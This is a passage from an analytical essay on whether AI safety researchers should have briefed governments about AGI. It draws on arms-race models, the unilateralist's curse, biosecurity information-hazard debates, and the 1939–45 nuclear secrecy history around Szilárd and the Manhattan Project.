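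The RAND model treats safety more crudely than the FHI model does. Precautions are all or nothing, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates makes nobody safer. But the RAND model is more useful to someone deciding whether to brief an official, because its results depend on what governments believe. A briefing that persuades them AGI will decide who holds power raises A − B, and one that persuades them a rushed AGI would be a catastrophe raises c. But the same briefing usually does both, and Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risks and rewards the same way. In their model, a government that fears the catastrophe still accelerates if it expects its rival to. A researcher who wanted restraint would have to convince both Washington and Beijing, and give each a way to check on the other.

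They also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each one. The smaller that chance, the more the ordinary profits from AI matter in the meantime. If those profits are higher when both countries hold back, restraint becomes easier to sustain, provided each can detect and punish cheating. So agreements about AGI may be easiest to reach while it is still distant, which is a reason to talk to governments early.

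*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. It models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence or pause, and assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if they race. When the perceived cost of losing control is high enough, each state prefers to pause even if the other doesn't. At lower perceived costs, a pause may require mutual trust, the leader may pause while the laggard races, or both may race. Two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, so the conclusion fits their institute's position. But the paper also finds that states race more when they are surer that superintelligence is possible, which is the best formal support for silence in any of these models. If doubt was holding officials back, a persuasive researcher could remove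 it.

More knowledge can be safer when players can watch and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change pace at any moment. If the danger is high enough, racing forever is not a stable outcome, because a firm does better to pause. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about knowledge partly because their teams choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that the question of whether rivals can observe each other and coordinate over time doesn't arise in that kind of race.

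The worry about a race is partly justified, because a race between close and hostile rivals for a decisive prize is dangerous in nearly every model. But no model shows that a researcher who mentions AGI to a government will start such a race.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that telling governments about AGI would do harm, and that ten researchers could each do it. All want what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that speaking would be good. The chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one speaks. With five researchers the chance would be 41%, and with fifty it would be more than 99%.

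This is the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares it to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. No one in the example is selfish or unusually foolish.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and suggest three ways to do so. They can pool their information and discuss it, though that is awkward when the dispute is about whether to share the information. They can adjust their own estimates by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one example with four people, each should act only if their estimate is at least one standard error above zero. Or they can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a vote, an institution or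 an existing rule. Tomasik followed an informal version of this advice when he asked two people before posting.

The size of the unilateralist's curse depends on whether people adjust for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, considers people who know they may be the deciding voice and act accordingly. Suppose 15 researchers each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a risky paper should be published. If they all act on their own opinion, a harmful paper is published 99% of the time. If they adjust, each researcher who favors publishing should do so with a probability of only about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper is then published 43% of the time, but a good one goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote makes the wrong decision on either kind of paper less than 2% of the time.

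The theory favours voting, but the discretion norm did not involve a vote. Tomasik wanted "careful consensus" before anyone approached governments. If consensus means that everybody must agree, any one person can block a good idea. If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a useful disclosure, at least one of them will block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. People who cite the curse to stop somebody from speaking tend to leave out this problem with vetoes.

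But voting works only if people make their mistakes independently. Ten independent researchers with a 10% error rate will produce a wrong majority about once in 7,000 tries. If all ten got their opinion from one colleague with the same error rate, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, described a population in which 90% take their view on some topic from one guru. Acting with the guru looks cooperative and acting against him looks unilateral, even if everyone who thought about the topic separately disagrees with him. The "wide consensus" that Flynn reported came from a small circle, so it may have reflected fewer independent opinions than the circle had members.

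Deference makes a shared mistake hard to correct. If the group's members don't talk to officials because they believe officials will either laugh or panic, nobody finds out how officials react. The commenter's advice, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", preserves private disagreement, which helps with errors of reasoning but much less with errors that only a meeting with an official would reveal.

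Bostrom and colleagues also admit that their principle can do damage where people are already too reluctant to act alone. AGI in the 2010s looks like such a case. Academics were already avoiding the subject because they worried about their credibility, and a duty to defer would have made them more reluctant to raise it.

It is also unclear whether briefing a government is a unilateral act in the relevant sense. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observed that institutions often contain the curse. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages exist to catch the problem. One conversation with an official is similar, because a national AGI programme needs budgets and the agreement of many other people. Armstrong thought future AI still required extra caution because it is a new and poorly regulated technology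 with a small chance of enormous harm, but that applies more strongly to building AI than to talking about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The least cautious of them then decides for everyone. A government is one of the few bodies that could stop that developer, if it knew there was a reason to.

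### A rule for deciding

The following rule is an illustration, and nobody in the field is known to have used it. It puts the race worry and the possible benefits of speaking on one scale. It needs five numbers:

- **q** is the chance that the government would notice AGI's importance anyway.
- **r** is the chance that telling it starts a race, if it would not have noticed.
- **L** is the loss from that race.
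- **b** is the chance that speaking wins useful safeguards.
- **G** is what those safeguards are worth.

Speaking does harm only if the government would otherwise have stayed unaware, so its expected harm is (1 − q) × r × L. Its expected benefit is b × G. Speaking is better than silence when the expected benefit is larger.

Suppose r is 0.3, b is 0.1, and L and G are both 10. The expected benefit of speaking is then 1. If q is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4, so silence is better. If q is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.3, so speaking is better. The two are equal when q is two thirds. Two researchers could agree about everything else and give opposite advice because they disagreed about q, a factual question about how much officials had already noticed.

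The size of L matters just as much. Someone who thinks a race would do ten times as much harm as the safeguards would do good should stay quiet until q is nearly 97%.

| Chance the government notices anyway (q) | Cost of speaking if L = 10 | Cost of speaking if L = 100 | Benefit of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 24 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |

L may be large for reasons beyond the temptation to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that researchers use existing AI systems to help with safety work. If a race makes developers replace each generation of systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one, and safety research lags further behind at every level of capability. But this applies to any race, including one that starts without a researcher's help, and the rule counts only races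 that speaking causes.

The readiness worry affects G. If good and bad outcomes balance, as in Muehlhauser's example of sign uncertainty, G is zero on average, and speaking is never the better choice, however high q is. That seems too strong, because an official who has heard about AGI can also do things that nobody has asked for yet, such as hiring people who understand it. A researcher applying the rule should also lower the estimate of b because of the curse. The person who feels most sure that a briefing will succeed is the one most likely to have overestimated b.

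The rule doesn't account for what the researcher says. A speaker can lower r by stressing accidents and cooperation over national advantage, as Brundage advised. The rule also treats "the government" as one listener, though a safety regulator and a defence ministry may react differently to the same warning. And it ignores the possibility that the government would notice eventually but speaking makes it notice sooner, which could leave years less for safety research.

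The rule also leaves out credibility. If officials dismiss a researcher, r is close to zero, so by the rule the failed meeting does almost no harm. The worry is that it lowers b the next time. That is a reason to wait for a good moment, but only if the researcher eventually uses the credibility.

The rule's most serious omission is timing, since it describes a single choice and researchers faced that choice every year. They could delay a warning but couldn't take one back, so it makes sense to demand a little more than the rule does before speaking. But q tends to rise as AI improves, so someone who kept quiet in 2013 because q was 0.2 had to keep estimating it, or they would stay quiet after that reason no longer held. Waiting may also lower b, because officials who find out for themselves will probably have heard from other advisers by the time the researcher arrives.

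## The model taken from biosecurity

FHI employed people who worked on engineered pandemics and people who worked on AI, and Open Philanthropy funded both subjects. Biologists had been arguing since at least 2001 about which findings were too dangerous to publish, because a published method might help somebody make a weapon. AI researchers at FHI could have found a precedent for keeping quiet about AGI in their colleagues' field.

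### Who is listening

Lewis, Millett and colleagues, from FHI and Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that most biological knowledge can help both doctors and attackers, so nobody can draw up a list of facts that are useful only for harm. They rejected the usual practice of asking how open or secret a finding should be, as if every finding had a proper place on a single scale.

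The danger of sharing a fact also depends on who might misuse it. A rogue state could exploit something that a lone terrorist couldn't. If the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, an easily discovered fact can be shared widely, because those groups probably know it already or soon will. If they are many and unsophisticated, it may be better to withhold even an easily discovered fact, since plenty of them would never find it on their own.

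Secrecy can also do harm by leaving well-meaning people unaware of how to avoid accidents and making defenders less able to respond to an attack. Trying to suppress a finding late is often the worst option, because attackers learn from the public row which result the experts fear.

Lewis and colleagues discussed three cases:

- **Mousepox (2001).** Australian researchers working on mouse control altered a mouse virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. The virus is a relative of smallpox, so some critics thought the paper should never have appeared. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same mistake with a contagious virus. Some experts thought the paper had helped, since it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs.
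- **Bird flu (2011).** Two teams showed that a very lethal bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing. A moratorium on such research followed, along with many high-level meetings, and officials later lifted most of it. The two sides never settled the argument.
- **Botulinum toxin (2013).** Scientists reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. That left fewer groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

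The toxin case is the most useful for thinking about AGI, because the people who withheld the information seem to have been wrong about how dangerous it was, and withholding it made the mistake harder to find.

Lewis and colleagues suggested that researchers think about hazards before starting work, ask how much a result adds to what is already public, and release it in whatever way helps defenders most and attackers least. That might mean checking who gets access, or publishing a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it. When it is unclear how dangerous a result is, they generally favoured caution, though they also thought information that clears up the uncertainty was very valuable. Their suggestions are about publication, and none of them is to keep a danger from governments.

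### Did public alarm create bioterrorists?

Lewis and colleagues also gave two examples of apparently harmless talk that drew somebody towards biological weapons. These are more relevant to AGI than the laboratory cases, because the harm came from showing concern and nobody leaked a method.

In April 1999, for example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief about a book he had been reading on such weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. A journalist found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

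*Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) linked this remark to a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, then US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. Leitenberg concluded that official exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in terrorist interest in biological weapons.

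The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague, so the message is good evidence that American alarm played some part. But it doesn't mention Cohen, and the Combating Terrorism Center says only that he was "possibly" the source. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to the leaders' longstanding ambition to get such weapons, which they regarded as a religious duty. These accounts are compatible, since a group that already wanted to kill on a large scale may have learned from American officials that germs were an option.

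The officials were also wrong that such a weapon was simple to make, as al-Qaeda found out. It started with a budget of a few thousand dollars and hired a microbiologist who couldn't obtain a dangerous strain. Leitenberg judged that the microbiologist's successor couldn't either, though an American commission reported in 2005 that the programme had got further than analysts had assumed. An information hazard comes from true information, and the officials' claim was closer to false advertising. One of the eleven experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* on the subject thought that science-fiction stories about killing a billion people from a garage might inspire an attacker, while an honest account of the cost, the delays and the chance of getting caught would put most people off. If that is right, accurate information is a better response to this sort of alarm than silence.

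The other example is a government, Japan. Lewis and colleagues say that Japan learned from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of biological weapons, that Western powers thought these weapons were useful. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, Ishii Shiro, who led Japan's Unit 731, reasoned that a weapon the whole world wanted to outlaw might be worth having. In 1928 he began touring Europe to collect research. The results were far worse than anything al-Qaeda managed. Carus's *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (2017) reports that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese people killed by the Japanese.

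This is the best historical support in biology for the worry about a race. But it describes only one ambitious officer's reasoning, and he had to win over his superiors before anything happened. Carus warns that much of this history is unknown, partly because people destroyed the records. It is also hard to see what silence would have meant in 1925, since a ban has to name the weapon.

The United States also reacted to a rival. According to *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, much of its wartime research on biological weapons was a response to a perceived threat from Germany, though Japan was far more active. As with the missile gap of the late 1950s, the country armed itself against a threat it had misjudged, and better intelligence would have helped.

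These cases show that alarm can attract the wrong people, but not how often it does, because historians remember warnings that backfired and have little reason to count those that led only to better defences.

### The advice to newcomers

Much of the community's caution passed from person to person, but some of it was written down. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), co-written by Chris Bakerlee, who worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, is for people in reading groups and introductory courses. It tells newcomers not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to stick to well-known historical examples, and to consult senior people before doing anything significant, such as publishing a blog post. The advice to consult senior people is meant to counter the unilateralist's curse.

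Their central claim is that discussing specific biological threats will often do more harm than good. They illustrate it with a made-up weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions it, someone will rediscover it in ten years and everyone will hear of it. If somebody mentions it today, the world is exposed for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half.

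Bakerlee and Alexanian mistakenly say this would add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. Half of 5% is 2.5% *of the total*, so if the total risk were one in ten, the addition would be a quarter of a percentage point. The calculation also leaves out anything defenders might do with ten years' warning. Bakerlee and Alexanian address that separately, arguing that biological weaknesses are much harder to patch than software, and that the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and good protective equipment, work against many threats without anybody needing to know the details of a particular one.

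They answer the complaint that these norms are awful for clear thinking with "Agreed, it's awful." They also accept that it is sometimes right to disclose a threat to a few people who could develop countermeasures, and they say experienced colleagues would reasonably disagree with some of their advice.

### Reticence that feeds on itself

Some colleagues disagreed, including Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who complained in the forum post *Bioinfohazards* that people shut down conversations by calling something an information hazard even when it was already public. The person objecting often couldn't explain why, since the explanation might be a hazard too. They worried that discussion would move to places with no norms, and that regulators and ethics boards can't stop dangerous work they never hear about.

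*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023) called this reticence "self-amplifying" and described its effect on junior people. Its author, whose research Open Philanthropy was funding, wrote that the funder effectively controlled entry to the effective altruists' part of the field, and that its staff were unusually cautious and had little time to explain themselves. Newcomers therefore deferred to senior people without knowing their reasons. One researcher described a "gospel" of a few approved projects that beginners fixed on because they knew these were safe to discuss.

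Withholding details also made advocacy harder. Protective respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion (80 million people at $500 each) and last around five years. Nobody will spend that without hearing a detailed argument, which advocates felt unable to give. One commenter suggested always using the least hazardous justification that would support a policy, since the risk of natural pandemics or laboratory accidents is enough to justify most policies. Another, who ran a local group, said that promising biologists and engineers heard no convincing account of the danger and went to work on something else.

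The sharpest criticism came from an expert who told 80,000 Hours anonymously that a small number of people had used worries about information hazards to gain a great deal of power in the field. The expert said these people made too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders could check their work to deserve that much trust, and that their models of the threat probably contained severe errors that nobody could find. Others in the same interviews wanted more caution, and one was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then publish an explanation of how to misuse it. Alexanian reported the same split over her own guidance. Some people thought it encouraged too much deference, and others thought that even warning newcomers about hazards drew attention to them.

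### What the AI field actually borrowed

There is little direct evidence that researchers modelled their discretion about AGI on biosecurity. In the surviving advice, Shulman started from nuclear weapons, and Tomasik, Flynn and Campos all argued from arms races. The dates don't support the idea either. Flynn reported his "wide consensus" in 2017, a year before Lewis and colleagues published, and the guidance for newcomers came later.

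Where the texts do refer to each other, biosecurity writers mostly borrow from AI safety. Crawford and colleagues used fears about the pace of investment in AI as their best example of an attention hazard. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend that biosecurity students read the information hazard policy of Conjecture, an AI company. The 2023 critic of biosecurity's reticence contrasted it with the "thriving online discourse on AI alignment", although AI safety had copied that reticence.

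The evidence that biosecurity influenced AI safety is that the two fields shared people and ideas. FHI had researchers in both, 80,000 Hours advised people entering either one, and Anders Sandberg helped write both the paper on biotechnology and the one on the unilateralist's curse. Both fields used Bostrom's vocabulary, and people in both checked with colleagues before posting. The habits of discretion in the two fields most likely grew from the same source and encouraged each other. Biosecurity probably made discretion about AGI look more responsible than it would have otherwise, but this is an inference, and nobody seems to have written it down.

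### Does it fit AGI?

Even if nobody deliberately copied it, biosecurity offers the best-developed case for withholding true information. Whether that case supports silence about AGI depends first on who might act dangerously on the information. Much of the caution in biology is aimed at terrorists, who are numerous, mostly incompetent and short of ideas. The worry about an AGI race concerns a handful of powerful states. By Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, an easily discovered idea is least worth hiding from such states, because they can find it themselves.

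A reasonable reply is that governments were capable of working out that AGI might matter, but in 2013 hardly anyone in them was trying, so a warning could still have taught them something. That reply gets weaker as AI improves.

The next difference, and the most damaging, is that biosecurity people tried to keep dangerous knowledge from the public but get it to officials. In biology, governments buy the vaccines, regulate the laboratories and track the outbreaks. One of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed argued that secrecy prevents governments from fixing the problem. The most cautious of the eleven wanted to avoid broad publicity, but still meant to reach policymakers. When Smith and Jonas Sandbrink studied how open science might increase the risk of misuse, they gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee, and asked people to send any potentially hazardous feedback by private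 email.

The discretion norm for AGI had this backwards. Bostrom published a bestseller and Tomasik and Flynn posted on open forums, but people hesitated to raise AGI with officials. If the aim was to help defenders more than attackers, this was strange, since only governments could regulate AI developers or sign a treaty.

Avoiding governments was less strange if the officials who would defend against AGI are the same people who would race to build it. A biosecurity researcher can hope that the health ministry will act on a warning and the army will ignore it, but even in biology that hope can fail. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the United States committed almost $30 billion to biodefence in four years, and Leitenberg thought the research was drifting towards violating the treaty that bans biological weapons. In his view, a government that had heard about a danger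 had begun to do the dangerous work itself in the name of defence. His account is the strongest evidence in biology for being careful with officials. It supports telling them about the treaty along with the threat, but it gives no reason to think that silence from biologists would have kept them calm, since they were reacting to the attacks.

Bakerlee and Alexanian regard well-known facts as generally safe to discuss, and their list of safe topics includes several that sound alarming. The idea of AGI would easily qualify. Their one exception is information that is public but obscure, because repeating it amplifies it. In 2013, the claim that AGI deserved a defence ministry's attention fit that description, but by the early 2020s it fit much less well. They also warn that an idea can go undiscovered for a long time, as natural selection did for about twenty years between Darwin and Wallace,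 but the idea of AGI was already in print.

In biology, a speaker can also explain why a threat matters without giving details that would help someone create it. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest describing to officials an imaginary virus that is extremely lethal and contagious, without saying how it works. This approach doesn't work for AGI, because the information people feared giving governments was how much AGI mattered.

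The commenter's advice to use the least hazardous justification has the same problem. Better ventilation protects people from both natural and engineered diseases, so a biosecurity advocate can honestly argue for it by citing only the natural ones. Some AI policies are similar, such as reliability testing, which is worth having whether or not AGI ever arrives, but an international agreement to prevent a race to AGI has no such second purpose.

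Finally, people in biology could sometimes review a decision to keep quiet, though they often did it badly. An advisory board read the bird flu papers before it recommended against publishing them, and other laboratories eventually checked the toxin. A government employee who discovers a weakness has classification rules to follow. Even the advice to newcomers is a dated document that invites objections and includes a form for questions. Biosecurity's critics still found that they couldn't see enough of the reasoning. The AGI norm had no comparable process, so a researcher who thought the reasons for it no longer applied could only raise the argument with friends who were following the same norm.

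## The nuclear precedent

In 1939 physicists had to decide whether to publish findings that might lead to an atomic bomb, and whether to tell their governments. AI safety researchers studied the episode while the discretion norm was still in force. In 2014 Grace interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, for MIRI (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), and a year later MIRI published her case study of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the case study was meant to check whether Szilárd had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and whether his story held lessons for advanced AI.

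### Szilárd's attempt at secrecy

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more atoms, and so on. He patented the idea and got the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Spencer Weart gives the fullest account of what Szilárd did next in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), based on letters and cables. In 1935 Szilárd suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then.

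In December 1938 German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilárd, who was now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

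On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also working on fission. He warned that bombs might be possible and said he might send a cable later if the Americans agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March the French published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

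The Columbia group had just found the same thing, and German troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and his friend Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to delay publication, and at the end of March their circle cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a Washington laboratory agreed to take part.

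The French refused because they believed in open science and thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They also feared losing funding if somebody else published first, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had announced their result before they did, so they thought the secret was out. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and by the end of the month German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

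This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one group's refusal was enough to defeat the others' plan. But in Weart's account, Szilárd also failed to persuade the French for ordinary reasons. He sent his cable late, and nobody the French trusted vouched for the plan. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them.

### The letter to Roosevelt

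Szilárd wanted to keep fission from Germany but was willing to tell friendly governments about it. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that warned of German research on nuclear weapons and urged an American effort to match it. Albert Einstein signed the letter on 2 August 1939. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Roosevelt knew of Einstein but had never heard of Szilárd, and Szilárd thought that what most scientists really feared was "to make a fool of themselves".

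MIRI concluded that the letter led only to an advisory committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. Spending figures support this conclusion. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) put American spending at $15 million over the first three years and more than a hundred times that over the next three. The letter is still often treated as the start of the bomb programme. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, for example, credits it with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the weapon.

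The change came largely through Britain. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent its report to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee. Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed the case in Washington. Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October, and in September 1942 the army put General Leslie Groves in charge.

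Soviet officials were no quicker. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov urged the defence ministry to develop atomic weapons, basing his case on research papers mostly published abroad (Maslov, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). That April the Radium Institute reviewed proposals by Maslov and his colleagues and called practical use "a more or less distant prospect" (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, 1941).

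Two governments received early warnings from scientists, and neither responded by rushing to build a bomb. The American government rushed to build one only later, when it was about to enter a world war and an ally had reported that the bomb would work.

### Censorship, and the man who noticed it

The Briggs committee didn't impose secrecy either. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilárd had already held back a paper on reactor design. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use cheap graphite. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result quiet after a senior colleague sided with Szilárd.

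German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed.

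In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that pointed towards plutonium, the easier route to a bomb, and scientists even in Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released the harmless ones and withheld the rest, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government official taking part. Unlike the discretion norm for AGI, the arrangement had named reviewers and a way to credit researchers for withheld work.

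The secrecy also left a visible gap in American journals. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, was serving in the Red Army when he looked through them and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have changed much. According to a 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in *The New York Review of Books*, it is unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself, because spies had meanwhile sent Moscow the British report. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also attribute the Kremlin's new interest to intelligence. Even then the Soviet effort stayed small, and in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*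 (2018), Holloway estimated that it had about 1,000 people, or fewer, in early 1945. Stalin made it a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000.

The official account of the project that the American government published in August 1945 is a clearer example of how silence can reveal information. The first edition mentioned a technical problem in reactors that the censors had meant to leave out, and they removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

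Both silences were informative because people had been talking before. AI safety researchers had mostly never pressed governments about AGI, so officials could not notice them stop. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing would be a closer parallel.

### Belfield's mistaken races

Haydn Belfield, who argued with Campos about the role of governments in December 2022, had written about Szilárd earlier that year. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argued that brilliant and well-meaning people had twice helped to start an American sprint against a rival who wasn't sprinting. The first group was the atomic scientists, and the second was the analysts who believed in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, including Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND.

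| Supposed race | What the worried side believed | What Belfield says was true |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany was racing to build one | Hitler decided against a full programme in June 1942 |
| Bombers, 1954–57 | The Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers | It had 30 of the main type in 1956, and they couldn't reach the mainland United States |
| Missiles, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would soon have several hundred long-range missiles | It had built almost none |
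| Biological weapons, 1970s | The United States would cheat on the treaty banning them | It had ended its programme |

The Germans decided against a bomb mainly because they thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because they needed the labour and materials elsewhere. The American project took about 0.4% of national income in its peak year. Belfield thought it plausible that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. He estimated that missiles came about five years early.

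He argued that secrecy had prolonged both mistakes. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and the authorities threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. The intelligence estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above top secret.

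Belfield worried that AI safety researchers would repeat the pattern by persuading themselves that China was about to build AGI and then lobbying for an American sprint. He calculated that a sprint taking the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. He also found life at RAND uncomfortably familiar. Ellsberg and a colleague had not joined its pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect, and Belfield had heard people worried about AI say the same.

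### Was the German race imaginary?

Commenters on the essay objected that Belfield was judging people by what historians learned later. One argued that nobody in 1939 could rule out a Nazi bomb, and that the sensible response was to weigh how bad that would be. Belfield agreed that the scientists were "arguably right" given the information they had. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a shorter version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concedes that they were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942.

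Ord goes further and treats the German threat as serious even in hindsight. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a bomb. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed. Ord thinks the biggest obstacle to a German bomb was that the Nazis had driven out many of Germany's best scientists.

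Roosevelt approved the larger effort eight months before the Germans decided against theirs, so the race was not yet over. But the Americans spent almost all of the money after June 1942, when they could have learned from accurate intelligence that it was. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant that supplied Germany's heavy water yet seem to have spied very little on the programme itself.

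Both sides feared a rival. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, later attributed his government's interest to news that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that the American government had not yet allocated money for a bomb, so it is unclear what news he meant.

Another commenter objected that Belfield drew his lessons from cases where people overestimated their enemies and mentioned the opposite cases only in passing. Belfield accepted that his examples couldn't show which mistake was more common, and said he had meant them as a cautionary tale. The Americans did underestimate the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, much earlier than they had expected. That surprise made officials readier to believe later warnings about Soviet weapons. According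 to Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), advocates of the hydrogen bomb then argued that the Soviets might be ahead in developing it, and they won over President Truman despite the opposition of his scientific advisers.

Belfield also claimed that not sprinting was the natural choice, since Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all declined to sprint during the war. This oversimplifies Britain's case. Holloway says that the British government decided in 1941 to make a bomb, though the Americans ended up building it.

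### What carries over to AGI

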